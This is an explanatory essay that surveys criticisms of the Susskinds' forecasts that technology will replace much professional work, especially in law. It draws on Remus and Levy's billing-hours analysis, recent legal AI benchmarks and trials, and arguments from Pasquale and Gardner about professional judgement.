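# Criticisms of Richard Susskind's Forecasts About the End of the Professions

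## What Susskind forecast, and by when

The professions are occupations such as law, medicine, teaching and accountancy, whose members are trusted, and often licensed, to apply expert knowledge for other people. Richard Susskind, a British author and adviser on legal technology, has forecast since 1996 that technology will take over much of the work of lawyers. Since 2015 he and his son Daniel have forecast the same for the other professions. Critics argue that professional work is harder to automate than the Susskinds suppose, that professional judgement involves more than supplying expertise, and that the forecasts' dates were either too early or too vague to test.

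Richard Susskind wrote his Oxford doctorate on artificial intelligence (AI) and law in the 1980s. In 1998 he became technology adviser to the Lord Chief Justice, the head of the judiciary in England and Wales, according to the host's introduction in Legal Talk Network's *Richard Susskind* (2020). Daniel Susskind, an economist, worked on policy in the Prime Minister's office before the two wrote together. On his publisher's blog, Richard Susskind noted that some critics accuse him of having said the same thing for many years, and he did not disagree. His underlying conviction has stayed the same, but the wording and dates of his forecasts have changed.

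### The forecasts in order

Susskind (1996), in *An Excerpt from The Future of Law*, the introduction to his book of that year, expected legal work to change from an advisory service into, in large part, "a form of information service". Providers would sell reusable guidance to many users, at a price hardly related to the hours spent on it, instead of advising one client for an hourly fee. Cheap guidance would also bring out latent demand, the legal needs that people don't take to a lawyer, usually because of cost. He foresaw "the demise of many of those routine legal functions" that lawyers then performed, but did not estimate how many lawyers would remain.

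The same introduction gives more than one time scale. Susskind wrote that the new legal world would probably emerge in the next century, and that "it would be silly to guess" precisely when. His general feel was that the main shift would come "over the next 20 years or so". He also claimed that information technology would affect legal practice more radically than any other single factor over the coming 50 years. He was cautious because in the mid-1980s he had thought lawyers would soon make wide use of expert systems, programs that apply rules drawn from a human specialist. Widdison (1996), reviewing the book in *Future Perfect*, took its time scale to be 30 years or more. Susskind later told Legal Talk Network that he had "essentially made a 20 year prediction".

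Jobs became central to Susskind's forecasts in *The End of Lawyers?* (2008). In *Legal profession is on the brink of fundamental change*, an extract published before the book, he pointed to the question mark in the title and said that he wrote "not to bury lawyers but to investigate their future". But he predicted that clients would stop paying expensive lawyers for tasks that systems and processes could do as well or better, and that the jobs of many traditional lawyers would be "substantially eroded and often eliminated". New law jobs would emerge, some of them highly rewarding, but lawyers who could not identify or develop a distinctive skill would not last long. The extract gives no deadline more specific than "coming years".

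In *Tomorrow's Lawyers* (2013), addressed to students and young practitioners, Susskind wrote that legal institutions and lawyers were "poised to change more radically over the next two decades" than over the last two centuries. That dates the forecast to about 2033, but he did not say in that sentence how to measure "radically", so it is unclear exactly what would fulfil it.

The claim widened in *The Future of the Professions* (2015). Bates (2016), in *Book review the future of the professions including teaching*, quotes its central claim that in the long run people will "neither need nor want" professionals who work as their twentieth-century predecessors did. Infolaw's *The Future of the Professions* quotes the Susskinds as expecting more disruption in the next two decades than in the past century, and "a steady decline in the need for human professionals in the long run". *Lawyers and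 AI saying Susskind is wrong* (Flaherty, 2016) quotes their forecast of technological unemployment in the professions over time, "by which we mean decades, rather than overnight".

While Richard Susskind was promoting the book, an interviewer for Canadian Lawyer's *Q&A* (2016) asked him whether the timeline was 10, 20 or 30 years. He replied that the book expressly avoided dates, but he predicted that the 2020s would bring redeployment rather than unemployment, and said that in the 2030s and 2040s "one can predict a more fundamental decline of the traditional professions".

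According to the Law Society Gazette, he warned a Law Society conference a month later that the profession had "about five years to reinvent ourselves" as legal technologists, and advised law graduates to become knowledge engineers, designers and process analysts. The five years were the time lawyers had to prepare, and he did not say that machines would have replaced them by 2021. Stowe Family Law's *Author of ‘The End of Lawyers’ predicts the end of lawyers*, a sceptical account of the same speech, adds a forecast that AI would answer legal questions and diagnose legal problems by the early 2020s. The Gazette gives the date of that forecast only as "in the coming years".

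*The robots are taking over, and the legal profession is not immune* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2017) summarises a podcast in which Susskind said that denial among leading lawyers had ended in 2016, that firms would spend the years to 2020 finding cheaper people to do the work, and that the 2020s would be the "decade of disruption".

This schedule rests on a distinction that runs through all his later work, between automation, which speeds up existing ways of working, and transformation, which replaces them with different ones. In *Richard Susskind Q&A*, he told Lippe that a lawyer who meets a client by video has automated the meeting, whereas a client who produces a document online without a lawyer is an example of transformation. At that time he called transformation "innovation", and he told Bay, in *Richard Susskind on AI, book writing with his son*, that the move to it would be commonplace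 in the 2020s. In the interview recorded in 2019, he told Legal Talk Network that the first 40 years of legal technology had largely been automation, and that in the 2020s technology would "in a dominant way" come to "replace rather than augment a lot of our old traditional legal practices".

Susskind's most recent forecast appears in the new opening chapter of the 30th anniversary edition of *The Future of Law*, quoted in Rose's *Susskind* (2026). He writes that "if pinned down to make a concrete prediction" he expects generative AI, the kind that produces text and other content on request, to be "reliable for most practical purposes" by the early 2030s. He expects that most such systems will by then "no longer require human supervision", and that a human in the loop will be more likely to diminish performance than improve it. The forecast covers what machines will be able to do, not how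 many lawyers there will be. He treats artificial general intelligence (AGI) separately, defining it as AI whose output matches that of humans on all cognitive tasks. The talk that launched the book had a conditional title, "What if AGI?", according to SCL's *The Future of Law* (2026).

The dates in the right-hand column below follow from the wording of each statement.

| Stated | Occasion | Forecast | Falls due |
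|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | *The Future of Law* | Legal service becomes largely an information service | About 2016 |
| 2008 | *The End of Lawyers?* | Many traditional lawyers' jobs shrink or vanish; new law jobs emerge | No date |
| 2013 | *Tomorrow's Lawyers* | More radical change than in the last two centuries | About 2033 |
| 2015 | *The Future of the Professions* | More disruption than in the past century | About 2035 |
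| 2015 | *The Future of the Professions* | Too little work to keep most professionals fully employed | "Decades" |
| March 2016 | Interview in Toronto | Redeployment, then a more fundamental decline | 2020s, then 2030s and 2040s |
| April 2016 | Law Society speech | Lawyers need to have become legal technologists | About 2021 |
| 2019 | Podcast interview | Technology mainly replaces old legal practices | 2020s |
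| 2026 | Anniversary edition | Most generative AI systems need no human supervision | Early 2030s |

### The argument of The Future of the Professions

Most of the objections are to the 2015 book, because in it the Susskinds give reasons for the forecast as well as dates. They drew on about 100 interviews and hundreds of published sources, and looked at eight professions, including the clergy.

In *The Future of the Professions*, a paper with the same title as the book, Susskind and Susskind (2018) argue that professions exist because no one can know everything. People who meet problems they cannot solve alone turn to those with "practical expertise", the Susskinds' term for knowledge, experience, skill and know-how. This expertise was scarce when it could be kept only in print and in people's heads. Societies therefore struck what the Susskinds call a grand bargain with the groups that held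 it. Each profession received the right, often exclusive, to provide certain services, and in return looked after its own body of knowledge.

In their view, the bargain now serves people badly. Most people and organisations cannot afford first-rate professionals, and many cannot afford any. The professions also work in old-fashioned ways, outsiders struggle to understand what they do, and only a few people benefit from the best expertise.

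To explain what machines can take over, the Susskinds break each job into tasks, many of which turn out to be routine. They give examples from every field they studied. In the lecture *What will happen when Artificial Intelligence and the Internet meet the Professions?*, Susskind and Susskind (2017) reported that eBay settled 60 million disputes a year online, 52 million of them without a human mediator. They also cited JP Morgan's software for reading commercial loan agreements, which was said to do in seconds what had taken people up to 360,000 hours. They use the term "AI fallacy" for the mistaken assumption that such a system must reason as a professional does.

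These cases show machines taking over particular tasks, some of them very large. They cannot show how much of a whole profession will follow, and a few of the figures come from the companies themselves. The Susskinds infer the rest from a trend. Processing power had doubled roughly every two years for half a century, and systems kept gaining abilities that experts had thought out of reach. Richard Susskind told the same audience that "there is no finishing line".

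Richard and Daniel Susskind foresee two futures for the professions. The first is further automation, "a more efficient version of what we have today", in which doctors and lawyers use better tools but work much as before. The second is transformation, in which systems gradually take over professionals' tasks, either working alone or used by people who are not traditional professionals. The Susskinds argue that the two will coexist through the medium term, but that transformation will prevail in the long run.

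Transformation need not mean that no human is involved. Susskind and Susskind list six ways of supplying expertise besides the traditional one:

- professionals who work flexibly through online platforms
- less expert people, such as nurses, who use diagnostic systems
- systems that engineers build from experts' knowledge
- online communities in which patients or clients share experience
- rules built into everyday devices and software
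- machines that produce and share expertise by themselves

Public debate tends to fix on machines working by themselves, and the authors warn that this is only one model of the six.

The forecast of unemployment also depends on a claim about demand. As machines improve, people have the advantage in fewer tasks, and the passage Flaherty quotes adds that there will not be "sufficient growth" in those tasks to keep most professionals in full employment. Someone could accept everything the Susskinds say about machines and still reject this claim, on the ground that people will ask for much more help when it is cheaper.

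### Four claims and their hedges

Critics often conflate four claims that depend on different evidence. These are claims about the direction of change, its speed, the loss of professional jobs, and whether the change is desirable.

Susskind is most confident about the direction of change. "I am certain there will be radical change", he wrote in 1996, in an introduction that otherwise called the whole book a "tentative hypothesis" and much of it "unashamedly speculative". He still allows exceptions. In the new chapter that Rose quotes, people "might" still seek out the finest lawyers in critical situations, and humans may remain in criminal law because society regards their involvement as important in itself. In their book, the Susskinds wrote that the professions "will steadily be dismantled", while in the 2017 lecture Daniel Susskind spoke of the dismantling of "parts of" them. This difference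 affects whether the continued existence of lawyers shows that the forecast failed.

Susskind is cautious in principle about predicting the speed of change, but he gives dates fairly freely. In 2015 the Susskinds said they were "not predicting that the professions will disappear over the next few years". Readers made their own estimates, and a reviewer for PracticePRO (2016) expected transformation to triumph "perhaps in two to three decades". Susskind's shorter-term forecasts, for the 2020s, concern how lawyers work and what they should train for.

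The job forecast has two stages, redeployment into new roles and then a fundamental decline in the 2030s and 2040s. Critics tend to quote the second. The Susskinds named 12 new roles for professionals in the hardback, including data scientist and process analyst, and added a thirteenth in the paperback. They were not confident that today's professionals would fill these roles, since many lack the training and do not see such work as theirs. A large number of lawyers in 2026 is therefore compatible with the forecast but does not support it. If technology merely continued to assist lawyers for a decade, that would count against the claim about transformation.

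Prediction and advocacy are hardest to separate on the question of whether the forecast changes are desirable. A reviewer on an LSE blog credited the Susskinds with explaining why professional institutions "will not, and should not, endure". In 1996, Susskind had already admitted that he mixed the two. He welcomed most of the changes he thought likely and had tried to separate "my predictions from my preferences", but feared that the reader would have some extra work to do. But the Susskinds, as quoted in 2Civility's *Future Law*, also hold that the professions, or elements of them, should survive where they "bring value and benefits that no system or tool can". They asked for public debate on tasks that machines should never perform, such as passing a life sentence or switching off life support, and worried that large technology companies might become the new gatekeepers of expertise.

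Those worries are hard to reconcile with the forecast's confidence. Susskind and Susskind reject technological determinism and say that how people use technology in the professions is "very largely in our own hands". If so, the long-run prediction depends on choices that legislatures, courts and professional bodies have not yet made, and they could decide to reserve work for humans even when machines do it well.

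Flaherty, a lawyer and consultant who admired Susskind's books, observed in 2016 that the critics largely shared Susskind's expectations for the coming decade, and that "the long run is the point of disagreement".

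## Remus and Levy's measurement of lawyers' work, and the reply

How much of a profession's work the Susskinds' examples cover depends on how much time its members spend on the tasks described. Dana Remus, a law professor at the University of North Carolina, and Frank Levy, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set out to measure this for lawyers. Their draft appeared on 30 December 2015, according to Legal IT Insider's *Can Robots be Lawyers?*, and they revised it for publication in a legal ethics journal. In *Can Robots Be Lawyers?*, Remus and Levy (2017) concluded that automation was reducing demand for lawyers' time, but by less than popular accounts suggested.

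### The invoices and the ratings

The data came from Sky Analytics, a consulting business that analyses law firms' bills for their corporate clients. It supplied invoices from 2012 to early 2015, and the 2014 invoices totalled $2.31 billion. Each invoice described the work by one of 114 standard billing codes, and Remus and Levy grouped these codes into 13 tasks.

The invoices leave out solo practitioners, who make up about 40% of practising American lawyers, and contract lawyers, whom firms and clients hire temporarily, often to review documents. Lawyers also have much discretion over which code to use. Legal research accounts for only 0.5% of hours at the largest firms, a figure that may be too low. A research director at one large firm told Remus and Levy that clients dislike paying for research, so the partner in charge of the bill may move the time to another heading, such as legal analysis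 and strategy.

Remus and Levy then rated each task by its employment effect, meaning the share of lawyers' hours spent on it that technology would remove. They interviewed computer scientists, software developers and lawyers over 18 months, but they call the ratings "eyeball" classifications.

Only document review in litigation, in which lawyers decide which documents a party must hand over to its opponent, received a strong rating. Predictive coding software was already doing much of this work in large cases. Lawyers mark a sample of perhaps one or two thousand documents as relevant or not, and a statistical model learns from the sample to score the rest, which may number in the millions.

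Due diligence, the checking of a company before a deal, looks similar, but Remus and Levy gave it a moderate rating. Software could find standard clauses in contracts, but lawyers also look for problems that nobody has anticipated. Legal analysis and strategy also received a moderate rating, because programs could predict some judges' rulings but a lawyer still had to interpret the prediction and advise the client. Legal writing received a light rating. Some commentators had pointed to automated baseball reports as a sign that automated legal briefs were close. Remus and Levy rejected the comparison because a baseball game has a fixed structure and a final score, whereas lawyers can use the same precedent to support opposing positions.

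### From ratings to 13%

The calculation for firms with more than 1,000 lawyers multiplies each group's share of hours by an assumed cut.

| Rating | Tasks | Share of hours | Assumed cut | Hours removed, as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Document review | 4.1% | 85% | 3.5% |
| Moderate | Legal analysis and strategy, document drafting, case administration, due diligence, legal research | About 39% | 19% | 7.4% |
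| Light | Court appearances, legal writing, advising clients, fact investigation, other communications, negotiation, document management | 56% | 5% | 2.8% |
| All tasks | | | | 13.7% |

Remus and Levy give the total as 13%, which they spread over five years because law firms adopt technology slowly. That makes about 2.5% a year. They did not regard this as small. Labour productivity in American business outside farming had grown by slightly less than 1.5% a year over the previous decade.

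None of the three percentages comes from a law firm. Remus and Levy assumed the 85%, setting it high to avoid underestimating the effect. The 19% comes from a bank department that dealt with problem cheques, such as those written on closed accounts. When the bank replaced paper cheques with digital images and reorganised the work, the staff needed for the same volume fell from 650 to 470, or 28%, and Remus and Levy attributed two-thirds of that fall to the images. The 5% comes from a study of 42 medical practices that were adopting electronic health records. The bank figure matters most because it was applied to legal analysis and strategy, which alone contributes 5.4 of the 13.7 points, more than document review.

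Remus and Levy also tested the common belief that junior lawyers were the most exposed. Associates in their first two years spent 8.5% of their hours on document review, against 1.1% for partners. But they also spent more of their time than partners on fact investigation, which is hard to automate, and less on legal analysis. Remus and Levy concluded that seniority and exposure were not strongly related. They did not apply their percentages to each group separately, but doing so gives a cut of about 17% for the newest associates, 14% for other associates and 12% for partners, so on these figures junior lawyers are somewhat more exposed.

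The 13% figure depends far more on the ratings than on the invoices. If technology also removed 85% of the hours spent on legal writing (11.4% of the total) and on legal analysis and strategy (28.5%), the overall cut would be about 42%. This is an illustration, not an estimate, but it shows that someone could accept all of Remus and Levy's data on lawyers' time and still reach a figure three times as high.

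### The reply: machines need not copy lawyers

The ratings follow from a distinction that Levy had helped draw. In 2003 he and the economists David Autor and Richard Murnane divided work into routine tasks, which people can do by following explicit rules, and non-routine tasks, which they cannot. They argued that computers would replace people in routine tasks and assist them in the rest. Remus and Levy applied this idea to law, writing that computers can automate tasks that are "structured" or "routine".

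Daniel Susskind (2017) answered Remus and Levy directly in *Re-Thinking the Capabilities of Machines in Economics*. He set out the reasoning behind the 2003 distinction. On that reasoning, people do many things by tacit knowledge, which they cannot put into words. A programmer can write rules for a machine only if someone can state them, so a machine cannot do a task that depends on tacit knowledge. The 2003 paper gave driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a cheque as examples. Machines later did both, although Levy pointed out to Susskind that the first driverless cars had little autonomy.

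Economists who kept the distinction explained such cases by saying the tasks had been more routine than anyone realised. Remus and Levy took this view of software that predicts a judge's decisions. They argued that if the predictions are good, the judge must have been following a tacit procedure, which the software has made explicit.

Daniel Susskind objected that the software's rules need not resemble the judge's. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined up to 200 million moves a second, which no human player does. A system for identifying skin cancer compared each image with patterns from 129,450 earlier cases. It therefore doesn't matter whether experts can explain how they work. Instead of asking whether a task is "routine", he proposed asking whether it is "routinisable", meaning that a machine could perform it by following some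 set of rules, whether or not a person works that way.

This is the economic version of the Susskinds' AI fallacy. In a speech that Rose reported, Richard Susskind said that lawyers commit the fallacy whenever they argue that their jobs are safe because their work requires thought and creativity, which machines lack. He proposes outcome-thinking instead, the view that clients want results rather than lawyers, so people should judge a machine by its results, whatever its method.

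The reply is strong against the general rule that machines cannot do work that depends on tacit knowledge, but Remus and Levy had not relied on that rule alone. They accepted that a statistical model could treat the steps between a lawyer's information and conclusion as a black box. Even the 2003 paper, as Daniel Susskind acknowledges, called it "a fallacy" to assume that a computer must reproduce all of a person's functions. Remus and Levy were also cautious because machine learning copes badly with situations unlike those in its training data, where a machine can fail even if it reasons differently from a lawyer.

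The idea of a "routinisable" task also has a weakness as a basis for forecasting. Daniel Susskind says the set of routinisable tasks changes over time and is likely to grow, but he gives no way to tell whether a given legal task belongs to it, other than building a machine that does the task.

Milan Markovic, a law professor at Texas A&M University, sided with Remus and Levy in *Rise of the Robot Lawyers?* (2019). He argued that most legal tasks are too abstract even for advanced deep learning, which trains large artificial neural networks on data. He wrote that finding a case that supports a basic point of law is very different from choosing the one that best advances a client's position. He expected higher-order legal work to remain beyond machines "for the foreseeable future".

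### Legal research in 2025 and 2026

Remus and Levy meant their ratings to cover roughly the next decade. Most of that decade has passed, and recent trials and benchmarks test several of the ratings.

AI now answers ordinary legal research questions better than lawyers who work without it. In July 2025, Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI products, put 200 questions on American law to ChatGPT and three specialist legal products for its *VLAIR* benchmark. Lawyers from a US firm answered the same questions within two weeks and could use any research tool except generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians scored the answers without knowing who or what wrote them, giving 50% of the weight to accuracy, 40% to the quality of the sources and 10% to presentation. The AI products scored between 74% and 78%, and the lawyers scored 69%.

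The lawyers still did better on four of the ten types of question, mainly where the answer depended on context or on synthesis that required judgement. The AI products' lead also came from a simplified form of research, in which each question was a single prompt that named the jurisdiction to search, with no follow-up. Remus and Levy had rated research as moderate because lawyers choose what to search for and then refine the search as they learn more. One task in an earlier Vals AI study required several steps of research through companies' official filings. Lawyers scored 70.1% on that task and the only AI product entered scored 55.2%, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025).

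Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* pointed out that the leading research vendors were absent from the July 2025 test. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested two of the best-known products on harder questions about how the law differs from state to state. Their benchmark covers every US state's unemployment insurance rules, which government lawyers had spent months compiling. Westlaw AI was right 58% of the time and Lexis+ AI 64%. Some errors came from missing the relevant statute, others from confusing related legal concepts or misreading exceptions.

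Public defenders, who represent people unable to pay for a lawyer, had a similar experience. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) describes a trial in which experienced defenders put 100 queries to Google's NotebookLM, which had a small set of relevant briefs to draw on. It reports that 66% of the answers had problems, including failing to deal with nuances of legal context.

Invented citations are the best-known error. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024) found that leading legal research tools gave false information between 17% and 33% of the time, although their makers had advertised them as avoiding the problem. By the time of its research benchmark, Vals AI had counted more than 370 reported cases worldwide in which court filings prepared with AI contained invented citations or incorrect legal analysis. Such errors limit the hours saved, because someone has to check each source before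 it reaches a judge.

Research is a small part of the dispute over hours, however. If the invoices are accurate, eliminating it would save large firms half a percent of their lawyers' time. The results matter more if lawyers bill much of their research as analysis, and more still if AI is also good at analysis.

### Writing and analysis

The best evidence on writing and analysis comes from *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026), which reports a randomised trial with 127 law students at two American universities. Each student completed two tasks without AI, two with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview and two with Vincent AI, which looks up legal sources before it answers. Practising lawyers helped design the six tasks, which included a client email, a legal memo, a contract and the analysis of a complaint. The researchers found productivity gains of 50% to 130% on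 five of the six. Both tools date from 2024, so the trial probably understates what current systems can do.

*New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI* (Needham, 2025) reports that quality also rose on four of the six tasks. The improvement was concentrated in litigation work and did not extend to drafting the contract. Remus and Levy had expected the opposite, since they rated document drafting as moderate and legal writing as light. Vincent AI produced about as many invented statements as the students working alone, and o1-preview produced more.

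These gains are much larger than the cuts Remus and Levy assumed. A productivity gain of 50% cuts the hours needed for the same work by a third, and a gain of 130% cuts them by 57%, although some of the benefit in the trial may have been better work rather than saved time. If AI halved the hours spent on legal writing and on legal analysis and strategy, and the other assumptions stayed the same, the total cut would be about 28%, twice the original figure. Students working on set tasks are an imperfect guide to experienced lawyers with real clients, so this too is only an illustration.

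Other trials support a large effect, with some qualifications. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* describes a 2026 trial with about 100 students. Those who used AI to synthesise legal materials did 50% to 70% better than the others, and they kept an advantage when everyone then wrote an analysis without AI. When everyone used AI to revise their memos, weak drafts often improved, but strong ones sometimes got worse. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a custom system for reviewing debt cases that creditors win because the debtor doesn't respond, and found that its users became faster and more accurate.

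AI has also done well without a person to guide it. Sixteen law professors wrote 40 questions that students might ask about contract law, answered them, and then compared their colleagues' answers with AI answers without knowing which were which. Stanford University's *AI outperforms law professors in blind study* (2026) reports that they preferred the AI answer in 75% of nearly 3,000 comparisons. They flagged 3.5% of the AI answers as potentially harmful to a student's learning, against 12% of their colleagues' answers. Many of the questions had no single right answer, and the questions required the kind of reasoning that Markovic had thought deep learning could not do. But explaining the law to a student carries less risk than advising a client who will act on the answer.

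Legal citations produced the most awkward result for the distinction between routine and non-routine work. American lawyers format them according to the *Bluebook*, a long and detailed manual, so the task is almost entirely rule-following. *Bye-bye, Bluebook?* (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol the exact rules it needed for each task, and the model still failed more than a third of them. With the rules, its success rate rose from 32.6% to 79.1% on citations to legislative materials but stayed at 10.5% on electronic statutes. Daniel Susskind was therefore right that the distinction is a poor guide to what machines can do. It can mislead in both directions, since language models write persuasive letters well but make mistakes in citations that a patient clerk could format from the manual.

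None of these studies covers the tasks that depend on dealing with people. Court appearances, advising clients, fact investigation, negotiation and other communications make up about 44% of hours at the largest firms. Remus and Levy gave them light ratings because they require a lawyer to respond to unexpected remarks and read emotions. Markovic notes that even Richard Susskind conceded, in *Tomorrow's Lawyers*, that technology could not replace oral advocates. These light ratings remain largely untested, but the ratings for writing and analysis now look too low.

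### Whether cheaper work means fewer lawyers

Even if each piece of work takes fewer hours, the number of lawyers may not fall, because clients may ask for more work when it costs less. Remus and Levy held the volume of work constant because billings at large American firms had barely grown since 2010, but they admitted that this assumption was unrealistic in the long run. To keep the same number of lawyers busy, the volume would have to grow by about 16% if the hours for each piece of work fell by 13.7%, and by about 70% if they fell by 42%.

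Frank Pasquale, an American law professor, raised growth in demand as an objection to the Susskinds in *Automating the Professions*, a review for the Los Angeles Review of Books. He accused them of the lump-of-labour fallacy, the mistake of assuming that the amount of work is fixed, so that whatever machines do is lost to people. He cited the economist James Bessen, who found that the number of paralegals had grown strongly since the late 1990s, even as software for searching legal documents became a billion-dollar business. He also cited David Autor's observation that automation can create more jobs than it eliminates. Remus and Levy mention a similar case in banking. Cash machines reduced the number of tellers each branch needed, but branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and for a time the number of tellers rose relative to the population.

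Automation can also create new kinds of legal work. Markovic points out that lawyers now negotiate and dispute the procedures for computerised document review, and that data privacy and cybersecurity have become lucrative specialties.

The Susskinds had anticipated the objection. In a passage that Pasquale quotes, they agree that "there is no fixed 'lump' of labour" but add that "machines might be better placed than people to undertake" the new tasks. Pasquale replied that people might equally be better placed than machines. Richard Susskind has since made the claim more firmly, saying in the speech that Rose reported that new jobs may well arise, "but in due course machines will take them on as well".

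Given this answer, the Susskinds don't commit the fallacy, since they don't assume that the amount of work is fixed. They have to defend a different claim instead, that machines will do most of any added work. The examples of paralegals and bank tellers are weak evidence against that claim. In both cases a machine took over one part of a job and people were still needed for the rest, so more demand meant more jobs. If machines could do the rest too, demand could grow without adding jobs. But the Susskinds have no comparable evidence for their claim, because most of the tasks in question don't exist yet.

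Law has an unusually large latent demand that could provide more work, and Richard Susskind expected cheap guidance to bring out this demand. Remus and Levy cite estimates that more than 75% of civil legal need in the United States goes unmet. They suggest that automation might serve this market instead of displacing lawyers, or might push lawyers to look for work there.

Early examples suggest that much of the unmet demand for legal help could be met without lawyers. DoNotPay, a program written by a British student, helped drivers overturn at least 160,000 parking tickets, and many of those drivers would never have hired anyone to contest a fine. LegalZoom, which sells legal documents online, told Remus and Levy that most of its customers would not otherwise have gone to a lawyer, although Remus and Levy noted that the company had an interest in appearing harmless to the profession. The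 invoices cannot show how large this market is or who will serve it, because they record only what corporate clients paid to law firms.

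## Whether professional judgement can be replaced

Frank Pasquale rejected the view of professional work as a set of already defined tasks, which underlies estimates of the hours that machines could save. In his March 2016 review for the Los Angeles Review of Books, he accused the Susskinds of confusing the professional role with the delivery of expertise. If he is right, a machine could match experts on every test of knowledge and still not do their job.

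### Pasquale's argument

Pasquale begins with professionals' independence. They work mainly for clients or patients, not bosses or shareholders, and to some degree they govern themselves. The Susskinds explain this independence as part of the grand bargain. Pasquale argues instead that professionals need it because their work keeps raising conflicts of values that no rule settles in advance.

Lawyers, doctors and teachers have no single quantity to maximise. A lawyer must fight for the client but is also an officer of the court. A doctor can sometimes lengthen a patient's life only by making the remaining time worse. A teacher has to choose between attending to disruptive pupils and sending them out so that the rest can learn. A system that optimises a fixed measure needs somebody to choose the measure, and professionals do much of this case by case. Pasquale writes that "task definition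 is a critical part of the job itself".

One of Pasquale's examples comes from American health insurance. Many policies cover only a short list of doctors and hospitals, so someone must decide how far a patient can reasonably be expected to travel to a gastroenterologist. Whether 25 or 50 miles is too far depends on local geography, car ownership and public transport. He argued that the law on such questions is complicated largely because people disagree about health care, so tidier drafting would not make it simple.

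Pasquale also discussed the decision to stop treating a dying patient. Relatives and medical staff make it together, on imperfect information, and people differ about what makes life worth living. Pasquale called it bizarre to map out every possibility in advance and mechanise the decision. The Susskinds had themselves named switching off life support as something society might forbid machines to do. Pasquale replied that the Susskinds would like to think such dilemmas are rare, but medicine is full of them. He did not try to count them, which leaves a gap in his argument, because the amount of professional work it protects depends on how often cases raise a conflict of values. Such conflicts arise in nearly all contested custody cases but seldom in drawing up a simple will.

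Pasquale also accused the Susskinds of reading the evidence selectively. A 2013 study by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated how likely computers were to take over various occupations. The Susskinds cited its conclusion that only 1% of tax preparation work was safe but, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books, ignored the low probabilities it gave for surgeons, nutritionists, clergy and teachers. The study put the risk to lawyers at under 4%. The complaint about selective citation is reasonable, but it adds little to Pasquale's larger case because estimates from 2013 are weak evidence about systems that can now draft a legal memo.

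### Closed systems and the new laws of robotics

The Susskinds expect technology to spread expertise to people who cannot afford it now, but Pasquale expected it to concentrate power. In the Los Angeles Review of Books, he wrote that wealthy corporations still held the sophisticated software for predicting cases, and that anyone who used an app to sue one would probably lose to its human lawyers. The companies that sell such systems usually keep the data and code secret, so outsiders cannot challenge or correct them. He called this a regression to "intellectual feudalism". He also imagined traffic cameras that fined drivers automatically, which would make some traffic lawyers unnecessary only by removing the driver's right to appeal.

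Susskind and Susskind share part of this worry, and call the rise of new corporate gatekeepers "a significant threat". Many people, though, would realistically get no help at all without a secretive machine, and Pasquale gives this too little weight. But a lawyer who abuses a client's trust can lose the licence to practise, and there is no similar penalty for a company's software unless lawmakers create one.

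In a later article, *Automation should complement professional expertise, not replace it* (Robohub, 2016), Pasquale wrote that doctors should be able to inspect the data that goes into medical software, restrict where hospitals use the software, and demand results that don't disadvantage particular groups. He wanted lawyers to have the same powers, and mentioned faulty divorce software that may have caused thousands of errors in the UK.

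In *The New Laws of Robotics*, an excerpt from his 2020 book, Pasquale proposes four rules for people who build robots and AI. Their systems should complement professionals rather than replace them, should not counterfeit humanity, should not intensify arms races, and should always indicate who created, controls and owns them. He bases the first rule on how much meaningful work matters to people's self-worth and to how communities govern themselves. He thinks robotic meatcutters make sense but hesitates about robotic day care.

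Much of the 2016 review predicted that disputes involving conflicting rights, unusual facts and open-ended laws would stay very hard to automate "for the foreseeable future". The book still calls cooperation between people and machines the more plausible future, but its rules concern what governments should permit. Because the rules are not predictions, better AI cannot refute them, and they cannot by themselves refute the Susskinds' forecasts. The rule about identifying owners does not require a professional to be involved. A company could identify itself as the owner of a legal advice system, accept responsibility for it, and employ no lawyers to give the advice.

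### Reasons and counsel

Remus and Levy, whose estimate of lawyers' hours gave the Susskinds' critics their main figures, also thought hours were only part of the issue. They imagine software that accurately predicts whether the American tax authority will audit a trust designed to shelter assets, and whether the trust would survive the audit. In their example, financial planners with wealthy clients buy the software and stop consulting lawyers.

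The clients lose an adviser who might tell them not to use a scheme they would probably get away with. Remus and Levy quote the American lawyer and statesman Elihu Root, who said that a lawyer must sometimes tell clients "that they are damned fools and should stop". The software is also built on the assumption that every client wants any shelter whose savings outweigh the risk of detection, but some only want to keep what settled law already allows them. And because it gives a probability without reasons, neither the client nor the planner can apply the answer to a similar case or argue that it is wrong.

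Remus and Levy were also concerned about how predictions could affect the development of law. Lawyers put forward new arguments, judges publish reasons for accepting or rejecting them, and later litigants build on those reasons or attack them. Predictions are based on past decisions, so if people rely on them when deciding whether to sue, old patterns may become entrenched. For example, a statistical model might reproduce, unnoticed, a court's slight tendency to favour litigants of one race or sex.

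Part of this objection is out of date, because it was about software that returned a number, whereas language models write out arguments. In Stanford's blind comparison, law professors usually preferred AI explanations of contract law to their colleagues' explanations. Remus and Levy had themselves expected computers to get better at combining existing arguments. But the explanation a model writes may not describe how it reached its answer. A company whose customers want aggressive tax advice also has little reason to urge restraint, although some law firms face the same temptation.

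Remus and Levy accepted that software could do some of lawyers' work. Under their proposed principle of proportionality, software that performs worse than a lawyer may still be good enough for a task, given its lower price. That trade may be reasonable for someone contesting a parking ticket but not for a parent in a custody battle. They wanted regulators to share in these decisions because first-time clients have difficulty judging the risk.

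### Gardner's two questions

The Harvard psychologist Howard Gardner admired the professions and feared for them before he met the Susskinds. In *Is There a Future for the Professions?*, Gardner (2016) listed among the usual marks of a professional the ability to make "complex technical and ethical decisions under conditions of uncertainty". He added that a profession is a role, so a terrible parent can still be a good lawyer if she acts on her profession's values at work and serves no special interest. Gardner thought the pursuit of money had weakened this ideal as much as technology had.

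The Susskinds learned of his criticisms through social media and wrote to him, and he invited them to brunch. He described the result in The Good Project's *Revisiting the Arguments of Richard and Daniel Susskind*, where he separated whether their predictions would come true from whether people should welcome it if they did.

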